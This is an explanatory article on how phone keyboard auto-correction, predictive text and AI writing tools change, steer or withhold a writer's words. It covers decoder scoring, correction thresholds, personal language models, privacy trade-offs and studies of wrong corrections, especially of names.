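# Predictive Text, Auto-Correction and the Writer's Control and Privacy

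## What do predictive text and auto-correction do to a person's writing?

Auto-correction and predictive text are features of phone keyboards, email programs and messaging apps that change or add to what a person types. *Auto-correction* replaces a typed word with another without the writer asking, usually when they press the space bar. *Predictive text* offers words or phrases that the writer can accept or ignore, shown in a bar above the keys or in grey inside the line. Newer tools work on larger pieces of text. A *writing assistant* suggests, completes or rewrites whole sentences using a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by processing a vast amount of it. A *messaging assistant* is an AI feature in a phone or messaging app that reads conversations to summarise them, answer questions about them or draft replies.

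Auto-correction changes text unless the writer stops it, while predictive text adds nothing until the writer accepts a suggestion. A phone can have both features on, so someone who finds an odd word in a sent message may not be able to tell which one put it there.

### One message on a phone

Suppose a friend texts about a potluck supper, and the writer means to answer: "I'll bring the soup. See you at six."

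Thumbs are wide and keys are small, so a writer aiming for the *b* of "bring" may touch the border between *b* and *v*. The keyboard's decoder estimates which key the writer wanted from the position of each touch and the letters already typed. If it chooses *b*, no *v* appears on the screen, so the writer does not know that there was anything to correct.

When a writer types "teh" and presses the space bar, auto-correction changes it to "the". iPhones do this by default. Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone* explains that the feature checks words against the keyboard's dictionary as the writer types and corrects the misspelled ones.

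As a person types, the bar above the keys suggests the next word, not always aptly. A Quartz reporter who typed "What's up" to a friend got the suggestion "What's upsetting". The software may also offer to complete a phrase, showing "See you there" in grey after "See you". On the iPhone the space bar accepts such a completion, but it also triggers auto-correction and ends an ordinary word, so it is easy to accept something by accident. Email programs also suggest phrases. The same reporter found that Gmail proposed "Hey Amanda" as the start of a reply to a woman of that name, and that Google Docs suggested "To whom it may concern" after "To" at the top of a page.

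Some features can supply text before the writer starts typing. Smart Reply, a feature of Apple's Mail and Messages apps, suggests short answers to an incoming message, and in June 2026 Apple (2026) announced that these answers could now draw on the user's own writing style. On the same day Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, which will write a full draft from a description of what the user needs. In Mail and Messages, the draft can match the punctuation and tone the user normally uses with that recipient. In Apple's example, Siri drafts short bullet points for a manager because the user usually writes to the manager that way.

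Finally, the writer can have software revise a finished message. *Use writing tools with Gboard*, the instructions for Google's phone keyboard, lists options including Professional, Friendly, Elaborate, Shorten and one that adds emojis. According to Google's *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026), Gmail's proofreader can suggest changes to concision, sentence structure and word choice, and recommend the active voice. Here the software is doing an editor's job, and "I'll bring the soup" is one of several sentences the writer might send.

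### Replacing, steering and withholding

Much of what predictive text and auto-correction do helps the writer. An *override* is any case in which the text differs from what the writer meant because the software changed it, steered it or withheld an option. Changing a friend's unusual surname to a common noun is an override, but changing "teh" to "the" is not, because the writer meant "the". Whether a change is an override therefore depends on what the writer meant, which the software can only estimate.

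*Replacing a word* is the most familiar kind, and usually the easiest to see and reverse. Since iOS 17, the 2023 version of the iPhone's software, the keyboard has briefly underlined each word it corrects, and tapping the word opens a menu for editing the correction. Gboard also highlights corrected words, and Android Authority, a news site about Android phones, found that tapping the highlight brings the original back as a suggestion. The site preferred this to Gboard's older method, an undo on the backspace key, which sometimes reversed a good correction when the user only wanted to fix a space. A writer who is watching the keys, or already on the next word, can miss these marks and send the replacement. Correcting a single touch, like the *b* above, leaves no mark.

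A rewrite on request also replaces the writer's text, but a whole passage at a time. The Gboard user sees the new version, taps "Use this" to accept it and can tap "Undo" to get the old one back. Undo works reliably, but the writer may not notice a reason to use it, because a small change of meaning in a smoother paragraph is much harder to spot than "soup" turned into "soap".

*Steering the choice of words* happens when a writer accepts a suggestion from the software and would otherwise have written something else. The writer can see the suggestions but not their influence. Undo is of limited use, because the writer can delete an accepted phrase but can't restore wording that was never written. Detecting steering therefore takes experiments that compare people who write with and without suggestions. *RE-AIMing Predictive Text* (Higgs, McCallum and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Northumbria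 University, cites two such results: predictive text made writing more predictable, and biased suggestions produced text with the same bias. Both come from writing tasks that researchers set, and Higgs and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether the effects carry over to everyday messages. Results for a bar of single-word suggestions also can't be assumed to apply to a writing assistant, which leaves the writer far less to decide.

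*Withholding an option* means that a rule stops a keyboard from suggesting a word or phrase, however likely it is to come next. Leaving out a word only because the suggestion bar has no room for it is not withholding. Apple's keyboard has such a rule for phrases on a "gray list". On the website Swipeblocked, Derik Kauffman has published the phrases decoded from the data files of iOS 27, the current version. There are 4,513 in English, with similar lists for 27 other languages and scripts. Predictive text never offers these phrases, and most of them cannot be entered by swiping (sliding a finger from letter to letter without lifting it), but they can always be typed one letter at a time.

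A writer who swipes for a blocked phrase sees a wrong word and can reasonably blame a clumsy finger. Nothing on the screen shows that a list of blocked phrases was involved, and Apple has not published the list, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms*. The keyboard can also change words already on the screen. Kauffman shows that after "Left wing", a swipe for "conspiracy" changes "wing" to "wrong".

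### From spelling checkers to drafted replies

The earliest spelling checkers for personal computers were often separate programs. Steven Sinofsky, a manager on Microsoft's Office team in the 1990s, recalls in Hardcore Software's *036. Fancy Wizard and Red Squiggles* that the word processor WordStar came with a companion program, SpellStar. The user finished typing, ran the checker, and went through the errors one by one, dismissing each false alarm. This was slow, but the software changed nothing without the user's approval.

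Auto-correction let Word fix typing errors without the writer asking. Word already had a little-used "glossary", which expanded a short phrase into a longer one when the user pressed F3. Dean Hachamovitch, a new recruit to the Word team, saw that the space bar, which writers press after every word anyway, could do the job of F3, and that Microsoft could fill the glossary in advance with common typing errors. The feature appeared in Word 6.0, which BuzzFeed News' *The Ancient Origins Of Autocorrect* dates to 1993, and Microsoft's advertisements often showed a large "teh" becoming "the". The software checked what the user had typed against a list of a few hundred known mistakes and made no predictions.

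Microsoft soon learned that people strongly dislike wrong corrections. Sinofsky writes that errors on even a few words felt constant to customers, and that a feature that did too much caused more harm than one that did too little. The Excel team resisted auto-correction of formulas because it feared the feature would insert the wrong one. For doubtful words, Office 95 instead used a red squiggle, which marks a possible error and leaves the decision to the writer.

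A radio host in Oregon wrote repeatedly to object to the word that Office's spell-checker suggested in place of Aretha Franklin's first name, and eventually complained to a member of Congress. Microsoft removed the suggestion and added names to the dictionary. It also did not want Word to flag obscenities or suggest their correct spelling, so it put them on a list titled "Words which should neither be flagged nor suggested," according to a passage from *Wired* quoted in Gruber (2014). Software has therefore withheld suggestions for almost as long as it has corrected text automatically, at first to avoid giving offense.

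Mobile phones had too few keys for the alphabet, so each number key carried three or four letters, and typing "the" meant pressing 8 once, 4 twice and 3 twice. T9, short for "Text on 9 keys", which the Seattle company Tegic released in 1997, cut this to one press per letter. The sequence 8-4-3 can stand for 27 strings of letters, but only a few of them, including "the", "tie" and "vie", are English words. The software suggested the most likely word and let the user choose another from a list.

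Touchscreens brought back a key for every letter but made the keys too small to hit reliably, so correction became central to typing after the first iPhone went on sale in 2007. Suggestions spread at about the same time. Higgs and colleagues trace predictive text back to aids for novice and reluctant typists, including a "reactive keyboard" its inventors described in 1990. By the mid-2010s predictive text was a standard feature of smartphones, including the iPhone from 2014, and had reached email. In a 2019 paper, Google engineers reported that Gmail's Smart Compose, which completes sentences, had saved its users more than a billion characters of typing.

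Tools that rewrite whole sentences are only a few years old. According to Cult of Mac, Apple introduced its Writing Tools with iOS 18, which came out in 2024. Gboard's equivalent began on Google's Pixel 10 phones and, Android Authority (2025) reported, started to reach other makers' phones in September 2025. Apple released its newer tools to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026. They include a proofreader that checks spelling and grammar as the user types, almost anywhere on the device. Apple's product page describes it as offering suggestions, which makes it more like underlining a possible error than replacing a word automatically.

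### What writers gain, and what worries them

People leave these features on partly because auto-correction helps them type. Kristensson's *Do you use predictive text?* describes a 2019 study in which more than 37,000 volunteers copied sentences on their own phones. Those who used auto-correction averaged 43 words a minute, against 35 for those who used no aid and 33 for those who used predictive text. The study compared people who already typed in different ways, so some of the gap may come from the typists themselves. A later simulation by Kristensson and a colleague suggests why predictive text saves so little time. Pressing a key takes about 0.26 seconds, while reading and choosing a suggestion takes about 0.45, so each look takes nearly as long as two key presses, whether or not the right word is there. Suggestions added two words a minute in the best case, when the user checked them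 only for words of six letters or more and only after typing three letters, and slowed typing by eight words a minute in the worst case.

Despite these gains, predictive text and auto-correction raise two concerns. The first is control over one's own language. People are judged by their messages and keep up friendships through them, but a message may now contain words its sender did not choose, or lack words the sender would have chosen. The second is that a small push, repeated across hundreds of millions of phones, could affect a language as a whole. Higgs and colleagues write that suggestions might spread stereotypes and gradually make minority languages less visible. They present this as a risk to investigate and note that the companies hold most of the data needed to do so. Some users object to the help itself. The top-rated comment on MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing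 Tools in iOS 27* (2026) was "Please tell me all of this can be turned off."

The other concern is privacy. Software has to read a message to predict its next word, and a keyboard handles nearly everything its owner writes, from search terms to medical questions. A phone can do much of this work without sending the text elsewhere, so the risk depends on where the text goes and who can access it there.

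Better prediction usually needs more of the user's text. The 1993 list needed only the word in question. Suggesting the next word requires the sentence so far, and Apple's predictive text also draws on past conversations and websites the user visits in Safari. Drafting a message that sounds right to a particular manager requires earlier messages to that manager. According to Android Authority's *Gboard could soon use your screenshots and chats* (2026), Google has been testing a Gboard feature that would read what is on the screen and use it to draft new text, with the processing done on the phone. The keyboard would then also use a friend's messages in the conversation, whether or not the friend uses such a keyboard.

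A larger general language model can improve the guesses without learning from the writer's own text, but it will not have learned the surname of the writer's friend. Google's *Fix problems with Gboard* describes Gboard's Personalization setting, which the user can turn off, as adapting the keyboard to the user's typing. Someone who turns it off for privacy may lose some control, because a keyboard that has not learned a name is more likely to replace it. Allowing the software to read more should reduce such replacements, but it probably makes steering harder to notice, because suggestions that closely imitate the writer's own phrasing do not stand out in a draft as a stranger's would.

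## How does a keyboard decide to change a word?

A keyboard changes a word when another word fits the writer's touches and the preceding text better by a wide enough margin. The keyboard's decoder makes this comparison. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's keyboard does it and cites research in which 8 to 9% of letters were wrong without decoding. At that rate, more than a third of five-letter words would contain an error.

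### From touches to words

The decoder starts from where the finger landed. A phone's screen senses the whole patch of skin pressing on it, but keyboards usually keep only the central point, according to *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (2024), a paper from Google. For each nearby key, a *touch model* then estimates how likely a finger aiming for that key would be to land at that point. It assumes that touches aimed at a key form a bell curve around the key's centre, so most land near the middle and a few land on the key next door. *Spatial model personalization in Gboard* (Sivek and Riley, 2022) showed that moving each curve to where one person's fingers tend to land helps in everyday typing.

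The next component is the *lexicon*, the list of words the keyboard knows, spelled out key by key. Gboard's has 170,000. The decoder doesn't need an exact match. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the same decoder, explains that it can allow for a missing letter ("farenheit") or ignore an extra one ("truely"), though this lowers the word's score.

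In some languages no list can hold every word. German speakers freely join nouns into single words, such as *Sommertag* ("summer day"). *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (Kabel, Hall and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Gboard's list lacked such a word, the keyboard might split it in two or, if one of its parts was also missing, change it to something else. The paper's solution was to store the parts, with rules for joining them.

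The *language model* gives each possible next word a probability, given the words before it. Gboard long used a table of how often short sequences of words occur. The 2024 version replaced the table with a small neural network that can use more of the preceding text, and that Google trains across users' phones without collecting their typing centrally. To keep the network fast, the engineers limited it to 30,000 common words. For the other 140,000, the decoder uses only how common each word is in general. A rarer word therefore doesn't become more probable when it fits the sentence, which puts it at a disadvantage against a common one.

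Finally, the decoder searches for the best path. Each touch could stand for several letters, so the candidates multiply quickly, and the decoder keeps only the partial words with the best scores so far, a method called *beam search*. After a touch near *m* and another near *a*, it might keep words starting with "ma" and, with a lower score, "na". At each touch it also checks whether the writer might have been aiming for the space bar, because people often miss it or hit *c*, *v*, *b* or *n* just above it, turning "how many" into "hownmany". The writer should see a response within about 20 milliseconds of each touch.

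### The scoring rule

For each candidate word *w*, the decoder multiplies two probabilities:

score(*w*) = P(touches | *w*) × P(*w* | preceding text)

The vertical bar means "given". The touch model supplies P(touches | *w*), the probability that someone who meant *w* would make these touches. The language model supplies P(*w* | preceding text). The decoder's confidence in a word is the probability that the writer meant it, calculated by dividing the word's score by the total for all the candidates.

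Suppose someone from the north of England, where many people call their mother "mam", types "love to my mam". The last touch lands on the side of the *m* key nearest *n*. To keep the calculation short, assume that "mam" and "man" are the only candidates.

| Word | P(touches \| word) | P(word \| "love to my") | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mam | 0.60 | 0.00002 | 0.000012 | 23% |
| man | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 | 77% |

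The touches favour "mam" by six to one, but the language model favours "man" by twenty to one. The keyboard therefore changes "mam" to "man", even though the writer spelled the word correctly and hit the right keys.

A keyboard also needs a way to score what the writer typed when it isn't in the lexicon. Ouyang and colleagues call the string of keys pressed the "literal". Gboard scores it with a separate model of how letters follow one another, and replaces it only if the best alternative scores higher by some margin. Without that model, an unknown surname would have no score and would always be replaced. A swipe has no literal. A straight swipe from *p* to *t* could mean "pit", "pot" or "put". Swiping generally can't produce a word that isn't in the lexicon.

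A keyboard can still change a word after the writer presses the space bar. "Food" is a reasonable way to start a sentence, but if the next word is "luck", the writer probably meant "good". The 2017 decoder could then change the earlier word. In a test where people typed quickly and ignored their mistakes, this cut the share of wrong words from 5.8% to 5.1% for tapping and from 11.5% to 9.2% for swiping. But the keyboard may also alter a word the writer has already checked. Ouyang and colleagues suggest limiting such changes to very recent words and to cases where the decoder is highly confident.

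### How sure is sure enough?

"Man" has the higher score in the example, but the keyboard could still leave "mam" alone. Whether it should depends on what each outcome is worth to the writer. Say that a right replacement gains the writer *B*, the trouble of fixing the error by hand. A wrong one costs *C*, the trouble of undoing it or the embarrassment of sending it. Leaving the word alone counts as zero. If the decoder's confidence in the replacement is *p*, then replacing is worth on average

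*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). That fraction is the correction threshold. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper from Microsoft Research, derived a threshold in this way for any program that might act on a guess about what its user wants.

If a wrong change is as bad as a right one is good, *C* equals *B* and the threshold is 0.5. The decoder's 77% is above that, so the keyboard changes "mam" to "man". If a wrong change is four times as bad, *C* equals 4*B* and the threshold is 0.8, so the keyboard leaves "mam" alone. The touches, the lexicon and the language model are the same in both cases. Only the designer's choice of *C* differs, and it sets how far the software defers to the writer.

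Horvitz also considered a third option, asking the user. A keyboard can do something similar by showing "man" in the suggestion bar. Suppose a right suggestion is worth half as much as a right replacement, since the writer has to notice and tap it, and an unwanted suggestion does harm equal to a tenth of *B* by distracting the writer. Replacing is then better than suggesting only when confidence is above 0.64 if *C* equals *B*, or above 0.89 if *C* equals 4*B*. These values are invented too, but as long as suggestions are useful and distract little, a keyboard that can make them should auto-correct less than one that can't. In LookOut, a calendar assistant built on Horvitz's analysis, users could set the thresholds for asking and for acting.

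*Effects of Language Modeling and its Personalization on Touchscreen Typing Performance*, a 2015 Google paper by Fowler, Partridge and colleagues, tested where to put the threshold by simulating Enron employees typing their own emails on a phone, with realistic errors in where each touch landed. Without a language model, 38.4% of words were wrong. When the decoder always inserted its best guess, it changed more than 3.5% of all words from right to wrong, and these false corrections made up nearly half of its failures. Overall accuracy was highest with a threshold of about 0.6, but the researchers chose 0.7, accepting slightly more total errors to bring false corrections below 1%. In the formula's terms, they treated a wrong change as about 2.3 times as bad as a right one was good.

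Overall accuracy counts every wrong word equally, so *C* equals *B*, and a decoder with accurate confidence should do best at 0.5. This one did best at 0.6, so it was probably overconfident. One likely reason is that it compared only words in its lexicon and ignored the chance that the writer meant a word outside it.

A keyboard can also penalise some changes more than others. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of "you're far" becoming "you're fat", which the language model might favour and which needs only a slip between *r* and *t*. Their decoder adds an extra penalty to any change away from a valid word, because such changes annoy people most. "Mam" gets this protection only if it is in the lexicon.

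### Learning one writer's words

The 77% in the example is right for an average writer. Across everyone's text "my man" is much more common than "my mam", but this writer's messages show the reverse. A *personal model* corrects for that by learning the words and habits of one user. The decoder mixes it with the shared language model, giving each a weight:

P(*w*) = 0.9 × P(*w* in the shared model) + 0.1 × P(*w* in the personal model)

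Suppose that, based on the writer's earlier messages, the personal model gives "mam" a probability of 0.05 after "love to my" and gives "man" zero. The mixed probability is then about 0.005 for "mam" and 0.00036 for "man". After we multiply these by the same touch likelihoods as before, "mam" has nearly 99% of the total. A weight of only 0.1 on the personal model is enough because its probability for "mam" is 2,500 times the shared model's.

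Learning can also cause the opposite error. If the same person writes "love to my man", and the touches favour "man" by 0.60 to 0.10, the decoder still gives "mam" a probability of 0.7. It would change "man" to "mam" if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.8.

Simulations suggest that the gains far outweigh such errors. In Fowler and colleagues' study, a personal model with a weight of 0.2 cut wrong words from 5.7% to 4.6% and false corrections from 0.70% to 0.39%. Of 45 simulated users, 42 did better. The three who did worse had all started with fewer than 1,500 words of their own text, so it may be better for a keyboard to wait before relying on what it has learned. *Language Model Personalization for Improved Touchscreen Typing* (Adhikary and Vertanen, 2023) ran a similar test with stronger models and 44 users, and personal models cut wrong words from 2.2% to 1.4%. Part of the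 gain came from learning which words a person uses together, such as their own name after "Best regards,", as well as how often they use each word.

The Enron employees probably wrote those emails on desktop computers, though, and the simulated typists always meant exactly what the emails contained. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on real phones, in which Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard used a new shared model for live typing. The new model brought almost no overall improvement, because after a while each user's personal model overrode it. Only the newest users gained, with an error rate of 7.2% instead of 7.3%. People who had used the keyboard longest had an error rate of 5.7% with either shared model. Some of the difference between new and long-term users may exist because people who were unhappy with the keyboard stopped using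 it, but it is still many times larger than the new model's improvement.

A keyboard can also learn a mistake. Someone who always types "definately" repeats that string just as another writer might repeat "mam". Once the personal model contains the misspelling, it scores well, and the keyboard may stop correcting it and start suggesting it. Fowler and colleagues found that adding every new word helped, but they left spelling mistakes out of their simulation and said that real ones might need separate treatment.

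Grammarly (2024) has described one such treatment for its phone keyboard. Filters first discard casual spellings, so the keyboard never learns "heeyyy" from "heeyyy pops". It learns "pops" but suggests it only after the writer has used it enough times. When the personal dictionary fills up, the keyboard deletes the least-used words, giving more weight to recent use. Grammarly found that users reverted fewer suggestions afterwards, but didn't say how many fewer. Counting uses catches one-off slips well, but it can't distinguish a habitual misspelling from a family nickname. The filters follow preset rules about what counts as a mistake, so someone who likes writing "heeyyy" gets no help from the keyboard.

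The keyboard can also learn its own mistakes. If it changes "mam" to "man" and the writer doesn't notice, a personal model that learns from the finished text will count one more use of "man" after "my". The next "mam" is then slightly more likely to be changed. A writer who does notice can undo the change, add "mam" to the dictionary or, as Google explains for Gboard, delete everything the keyboard has learned.

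### What the makers measure

Google judges Gboard's decoder largely by typing speed in words per minute and by the *Words Modified Ratio*, the share of words that users change while typing or after entering them. Google can't ask millions of people what they meant by each word, so it uses the ratio as a proxy for the error rate, assuming that people fix what is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used both measures to test the new neural language model on random samples of Gboard users, including 14 million typing in US English. Before the change, users modified between 4.5% and 7% of words, depending on the language. The new model reduced this by 0.26% for US English and by up to 1.19% for British English, and raised typing speed by 0.06% to 0.59%. These changes are relative, so cutting 7% by 1.19% leaves 6.92%, and even in the best case a writer changes about one word fewer in every 1,200. Google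 treats any relative improvement above 0.1% as significant, because engineers have been refining the decoder for over a decade, large gains are rare, and small ones add up across hundreds of millions of users.

The ratio misses errors that the writer doesn't notice, though. If the keyboard changes "mam" to "man" and the writer sends the message without noticing, no one modifies the word, so the change counts as a success. Typing speed doesn't drop either. If the writer catches the change and restores "mam", both figures get worse. A company that set its correction threshold by this ratio alone would set it too low, because the ratio leaves out the most damaging errors, the ones that reach the reader. The ratio also goes up when nothing went wrong, for example when someone changes their mind and replaces "good" with "great".

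An average can also hide who bears the errors. A keyboard may work well for people whose friends have common names and badly for people whose friends don't, and a change that helps the first group a little can harm the second a lot without changing the average. The ratio also doesn't capture cases where a suggestion steers what someone writes, because a writer who accepts a suggestion has no reason to modify it.

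Tests with known text can catch the silent errors. Google has recordings of 50 volunteers typing the same 50 sentences. A program replays their touches and compares the decoder's output with the original sentences. Zhang and colleagues reported only the neural model's speed from this test. Copied sentences are also unlikely to contain many of the names, nicknames and dialect words that cause errors.

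### When software rewrites the whole sentence

Large language models can do the decoder's work and much more. *KeySense* (2026), a study of typing with all ten fingers resting on a touchscreen, used one to decode single words. It did better than the usual statistical decoders on medium and long words, but they remained strong on very short ones. Like them, it struggled with words outside its vocabulary. Google's engineers have tried replacing their decoder with a neural network, and they give two reasons for holding back. The quality isn't yet as good, and they can't correct the network's errors by adjusting a weight, as they can with the present decoder.

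In all these systems, the keys a person touches limit what the keyboard can write. "Mam" may become "man" but not "mother", because nobody aiming for "mother" would touch those keys. A model that rewrites a sentence isn't limited this way. It produces whatever text seems to fit its instructions, so it can change the meaning as easily as the spelling.

According to Google, Gboard's proofreader can correct the typos, grammar and punctuation in an entire text box with one tap on "Fix it". If a paragraph needs ten changes and each independently has a 95% chance of being what the writer wants, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

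Dictation takes this further. In May 2026 Google announced Rambler, a voice mode for Gboard that removes hesitations and repetitions. Writing for Google in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Brooks (2026) says Rambler will "take the important parts" of what someone says and fit them into a concise message. Rambler therefore has to judge which parts are important. Dropping "six" from "see you at six, no, seven" is clearly right, but dropping an aside about why the time changed may not be.

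Droid Life, an Android news site, tried Rambler for a week on Google's Pixel 11 phones and liked it. Long messages came out cleaner and still sounded like the speaker, the site found. The text appears all at once after the person has finished talking, so they can't catch errors as they happen, as a typist can. Rambler will also change the tone or add emoji on request, and the user can undo those edits or open the full transcript. The transcript serves the same purpose as the literal in typing, though it is also a model's guess at what the person said.

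*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), a paper on using large language models to correct speech transcripts, shows how such a model can go wrong. When simply asked to correct the text, a model sometimes added words the speaker hadn't said or changed grammar that the transcript had recorded accurately. For one sentence, it returned nothing. Because these failures came from a simple instruction, they don't show how often a finished product like Rambler makes them. The paper proposes checking each correction and keeping the original text unless the correction passes, which is another form of correction threshold.

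SwiftKey's equivalent of Gboard's Rambler mode makes fewer changes to what a person dictates. In September, Gangwar found it in a test version of the keyboard (*SwiftKey's answer to Gboard's Rambler mode has one big privacy advantage*, 2026). It works only in English and runs entirely on the phone. It punctuates speech and cleans it up, but can't rewrite it or adjust its tone. That makes it less useful for writing a polished email, but also less likely to alter what the speaker meant.

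Rambler also has a form of personal model. Android Authority's *Gboard's Rambler could learn your slang as you speak along* (2026) reported that Rambler can use the user's existing Gboard dictionary and save words it hears in its own dictionary. This should help keep "mam" unchanged in the message, but it doesn't affect which of the speaker's sentences Rambler leaves out.

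## How often is auto-correction wrong, and whose words does it change?

In an experiment that logged every auto-correction, 93% produced the word the person was trying to type. The wrong corrections included many names, so a writer whose name the keyboard doesn't recognise can get far more of them than the average person, and on the same word each time.

### How much time auto-correction saves

The main evidence that auto-correction speeds up typing is the 2019 copying study of more than 37,000 volunteers, *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues). Its full results are less clear-cut than the averages given earlier. The volunteers were visitors to a typing-test website who each copied 15 English sentences. The researchers also drew a sample of 1,475 Americans whose age, gender and type of phone matched the US population.

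| Aid used | All volunteers (words a minute) | US sample (words a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| Auto-correction only | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Predictive text only | 32.8 | 35.4 |
| Auto-correction and predictive text | 35.7 | 37.3 |

The average of 43 words a minute is for people who used only auto-correction. Those who combined it with predictive text were barely faster than people who used neither. In the US sample, the advantage of auto-correction alone was 3.5 words a minute rather than nearly nine and wasn't statistically significant, although a smaller sample makes a real difference harder to detect.

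Volunteers chose their own settings, so good typists may be more likely to keep auto-correction on. The way people were sorted into groups could also have widened the gap. A web page can't read a phone's settings, so a program inferred corrections by looking for several letters changing at once at the end of a word. Someone who had auto-correction on but made no mistakes would have counted as using no aid. Slow, careful typists may therefore have been put in the "none" group, and fast, careless ones in the auto-correction group. The program also mislabelled some events. In a check against video recordings, 11 of the 43 it labelled as corrections were something else.

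Having people copy sentences probably also makes auto-correction look more accurate than it is in everyday writing. The sentences came from Enron employees' emails and from news reports, and only about 1 to 2% of their words fell outside a standard vocabulary. Palin and colleagues cite a figure above 20% for Twitter. They argue that keyboards learn their users' words, which would shrink the difference, but a keyboard can still change a new word before learning it. People who copy a sentence also have the correct spelling in front of them.

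FCAI's *Smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards* (2019), a study summary from a Finnish AI research centre, repeats the researchers' advice to type with two thumbs and turn auto-correction on. The study shows only that faster typists tend to do these things, though the advice may well be good for many people.

### What happens when a correction is wrong

To count wrong corrections, researchers need to know what each person meant to write and what the keyboard changed. Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, did this by building their own auto-correction. They recruited 170 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and had them switch off their phones' correction and suggestions. Participants then copied 30 short phrases into a web page that had its own versions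 of both. The researchers analysed data from 150 of them.

The substitute was cruder than a modern decoder. It compared what someone typed with a list of 40,000 common words and replaced a misspelling with a listed word one or two single-letter changes away. It ignored where the finger had landed. The researchers judged it similar to the older Android keyboards that many people were still using.

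Auto-correction made 1,238 corrections in 4,500 phrases, and about 87 of them were wrong, or roughly one in every 50 phrases. The names it changed included Diane, Stan, Doyle, Gallup and Omaha. Other failures began with a typing slip. One person aiming for "should" typed "sholid", which became "solid", and another who meant "am" typed "ma" and got "man".

Participants undid 30% of the wrong corrections at once and fixed another 34% later. They left 36% in the text because they didn't notice or didn't care, and the log can't show which. They were copying strangers' phrases for a dollar, so people may check their own messages more carefully. But someone writing their own message has no correct version on the screen to compare it with.

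Fixing a wrong correction took 5.5 seconds on average. In phrases where people fixed their own slips, they spent 2.7 seconds doing so. These times allow a rough check on the correction threshold, *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B*, the trouble a right change saves, is 2.7 and *C*, the trouble a wrong one causes, is 5.5, a keyboard should replace a word only when the change is at least 67% likely to be right. That is close to the 0.7 that Google's researchers chose in their simulation. Some phrases needed more than one fix, so the saving per word was probably smaller and the right threshold a little higher, and counting the embarrassment of wrong corrections would raise it further.

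Alharbi and colleagues conclude that auto-correction had no effect on typing speed, because phrases with a correction took about as long to type as phrases without one. But a correction happens only after the typist has slipped, so equal speed could mean that the software made up for the time lost to the slip. Their result for predictive text agrees better with earlier work. Words picked from the suggestion bar took about two seconds longer to enter than the average word, though they were also somewhat longer.

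The software corrected 3% of all words, by the researchers' count. If 7% of those corrections were wrong, it wrongly changed about two words in every thousand. In the Google simulation, the figure was seven per thousand, or four once the keyboard had learned the writer's habits. That simulation used a better decoder, but its text was real emails full of names. Both studies are several years old, and today's keyboards may do better, but the Words Modified Ratio can't show whether they do.

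*Auto-Cucumber*, a 2022 experiment by Alharbi and Stuerzlinger, controlled how often auto-correction failed and measured typists' frustration. The software had a copy of each phrase people were asked to type, so it could fix every mistake or deliberately insert a similar wrong word. Twenty students at a Canadian university typed under one of four conditions, with five students in each: perfect correction, correction that failed 10% of the time, correction that failed 20% of the time, and no correction. After every five phrases, they rated their frustration, effort, and mental and physical demand from 1 to 7. In a pilot, failure rates above 25% had left people thoroughly confused.

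Perfect correction was the fastest and least frustrating. Correction with a 20% failure rate and no correction were the most frustrating, and having no correction was also the most mentally demanding. The students with no correction complained most freely as they typed. So correction that goes wrong one time in five may feel no worse than fixing every mistake by hand, at least to people used to auto-correction. Nine in ten of these students normally kept it on.

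Five people per condition is very few. The analysis also treated the students' 140 ratings as independent, although each student gave seven, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The stakes were low too, since nobody was going to read the phrases. In interviews, the students described much more serious errors, for which a few seconds of lost time is a poor measure. One had sent a family group a greeting in which "dear" had become "dead". Another's phone had replaced a surname with a slang word in a group chat, and three had sent their employers emails containing slang they hadn't typed.

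### Names

Decoders are most likely to override a correctly typed word when it is a name, because most names have a low probability in the language model. Cathal Wogan, a campaigner on the issue, told a reporter that phones tend to change "Cathal" to "Cathedral" or "Catholic" (The Star, *'I Am Not A Typo'*, 2024).

Wogan's campaign, also called I Am Not A Typo, began in Britain in March 2024. Its members checked every name given to at least three babies in England and Wales in a year against the British English dictionary in Microsoft Word. Word marked 5,492 of the 13,532 names, or 41%, as possible errors, Creative Moment reports in *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK) dictionaries*. It marked Esmae, a name given to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, which was given to 36 babies in the same period. When the campaign repeated the test on the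 names of babies born in 2023, Word marked 43%, MadTech Mag (2025) reported.

These figures come from a test of a spelling checker, although people often cite them as evidence about auto-correction. Word put a red line under the names and left them as typed. The figures count names, not children, and most of the marked names are rare. The tenth most common marked girls' name in 2023, Inaaya, went to 94 babies. Among the 100 most popular names in Wales, Word marked seven for girls and six for boys, according to Cambrian News' *Microsoft adds Welsh names to dictionaries thanks to campaign*. The share of children with a marked name was therefore probably well below 41%. However, the test may have undercounted marked Irish names. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024) points out that the official statistics leave out the accents on Irish names,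 so the campaign couldn't test the full spellings.

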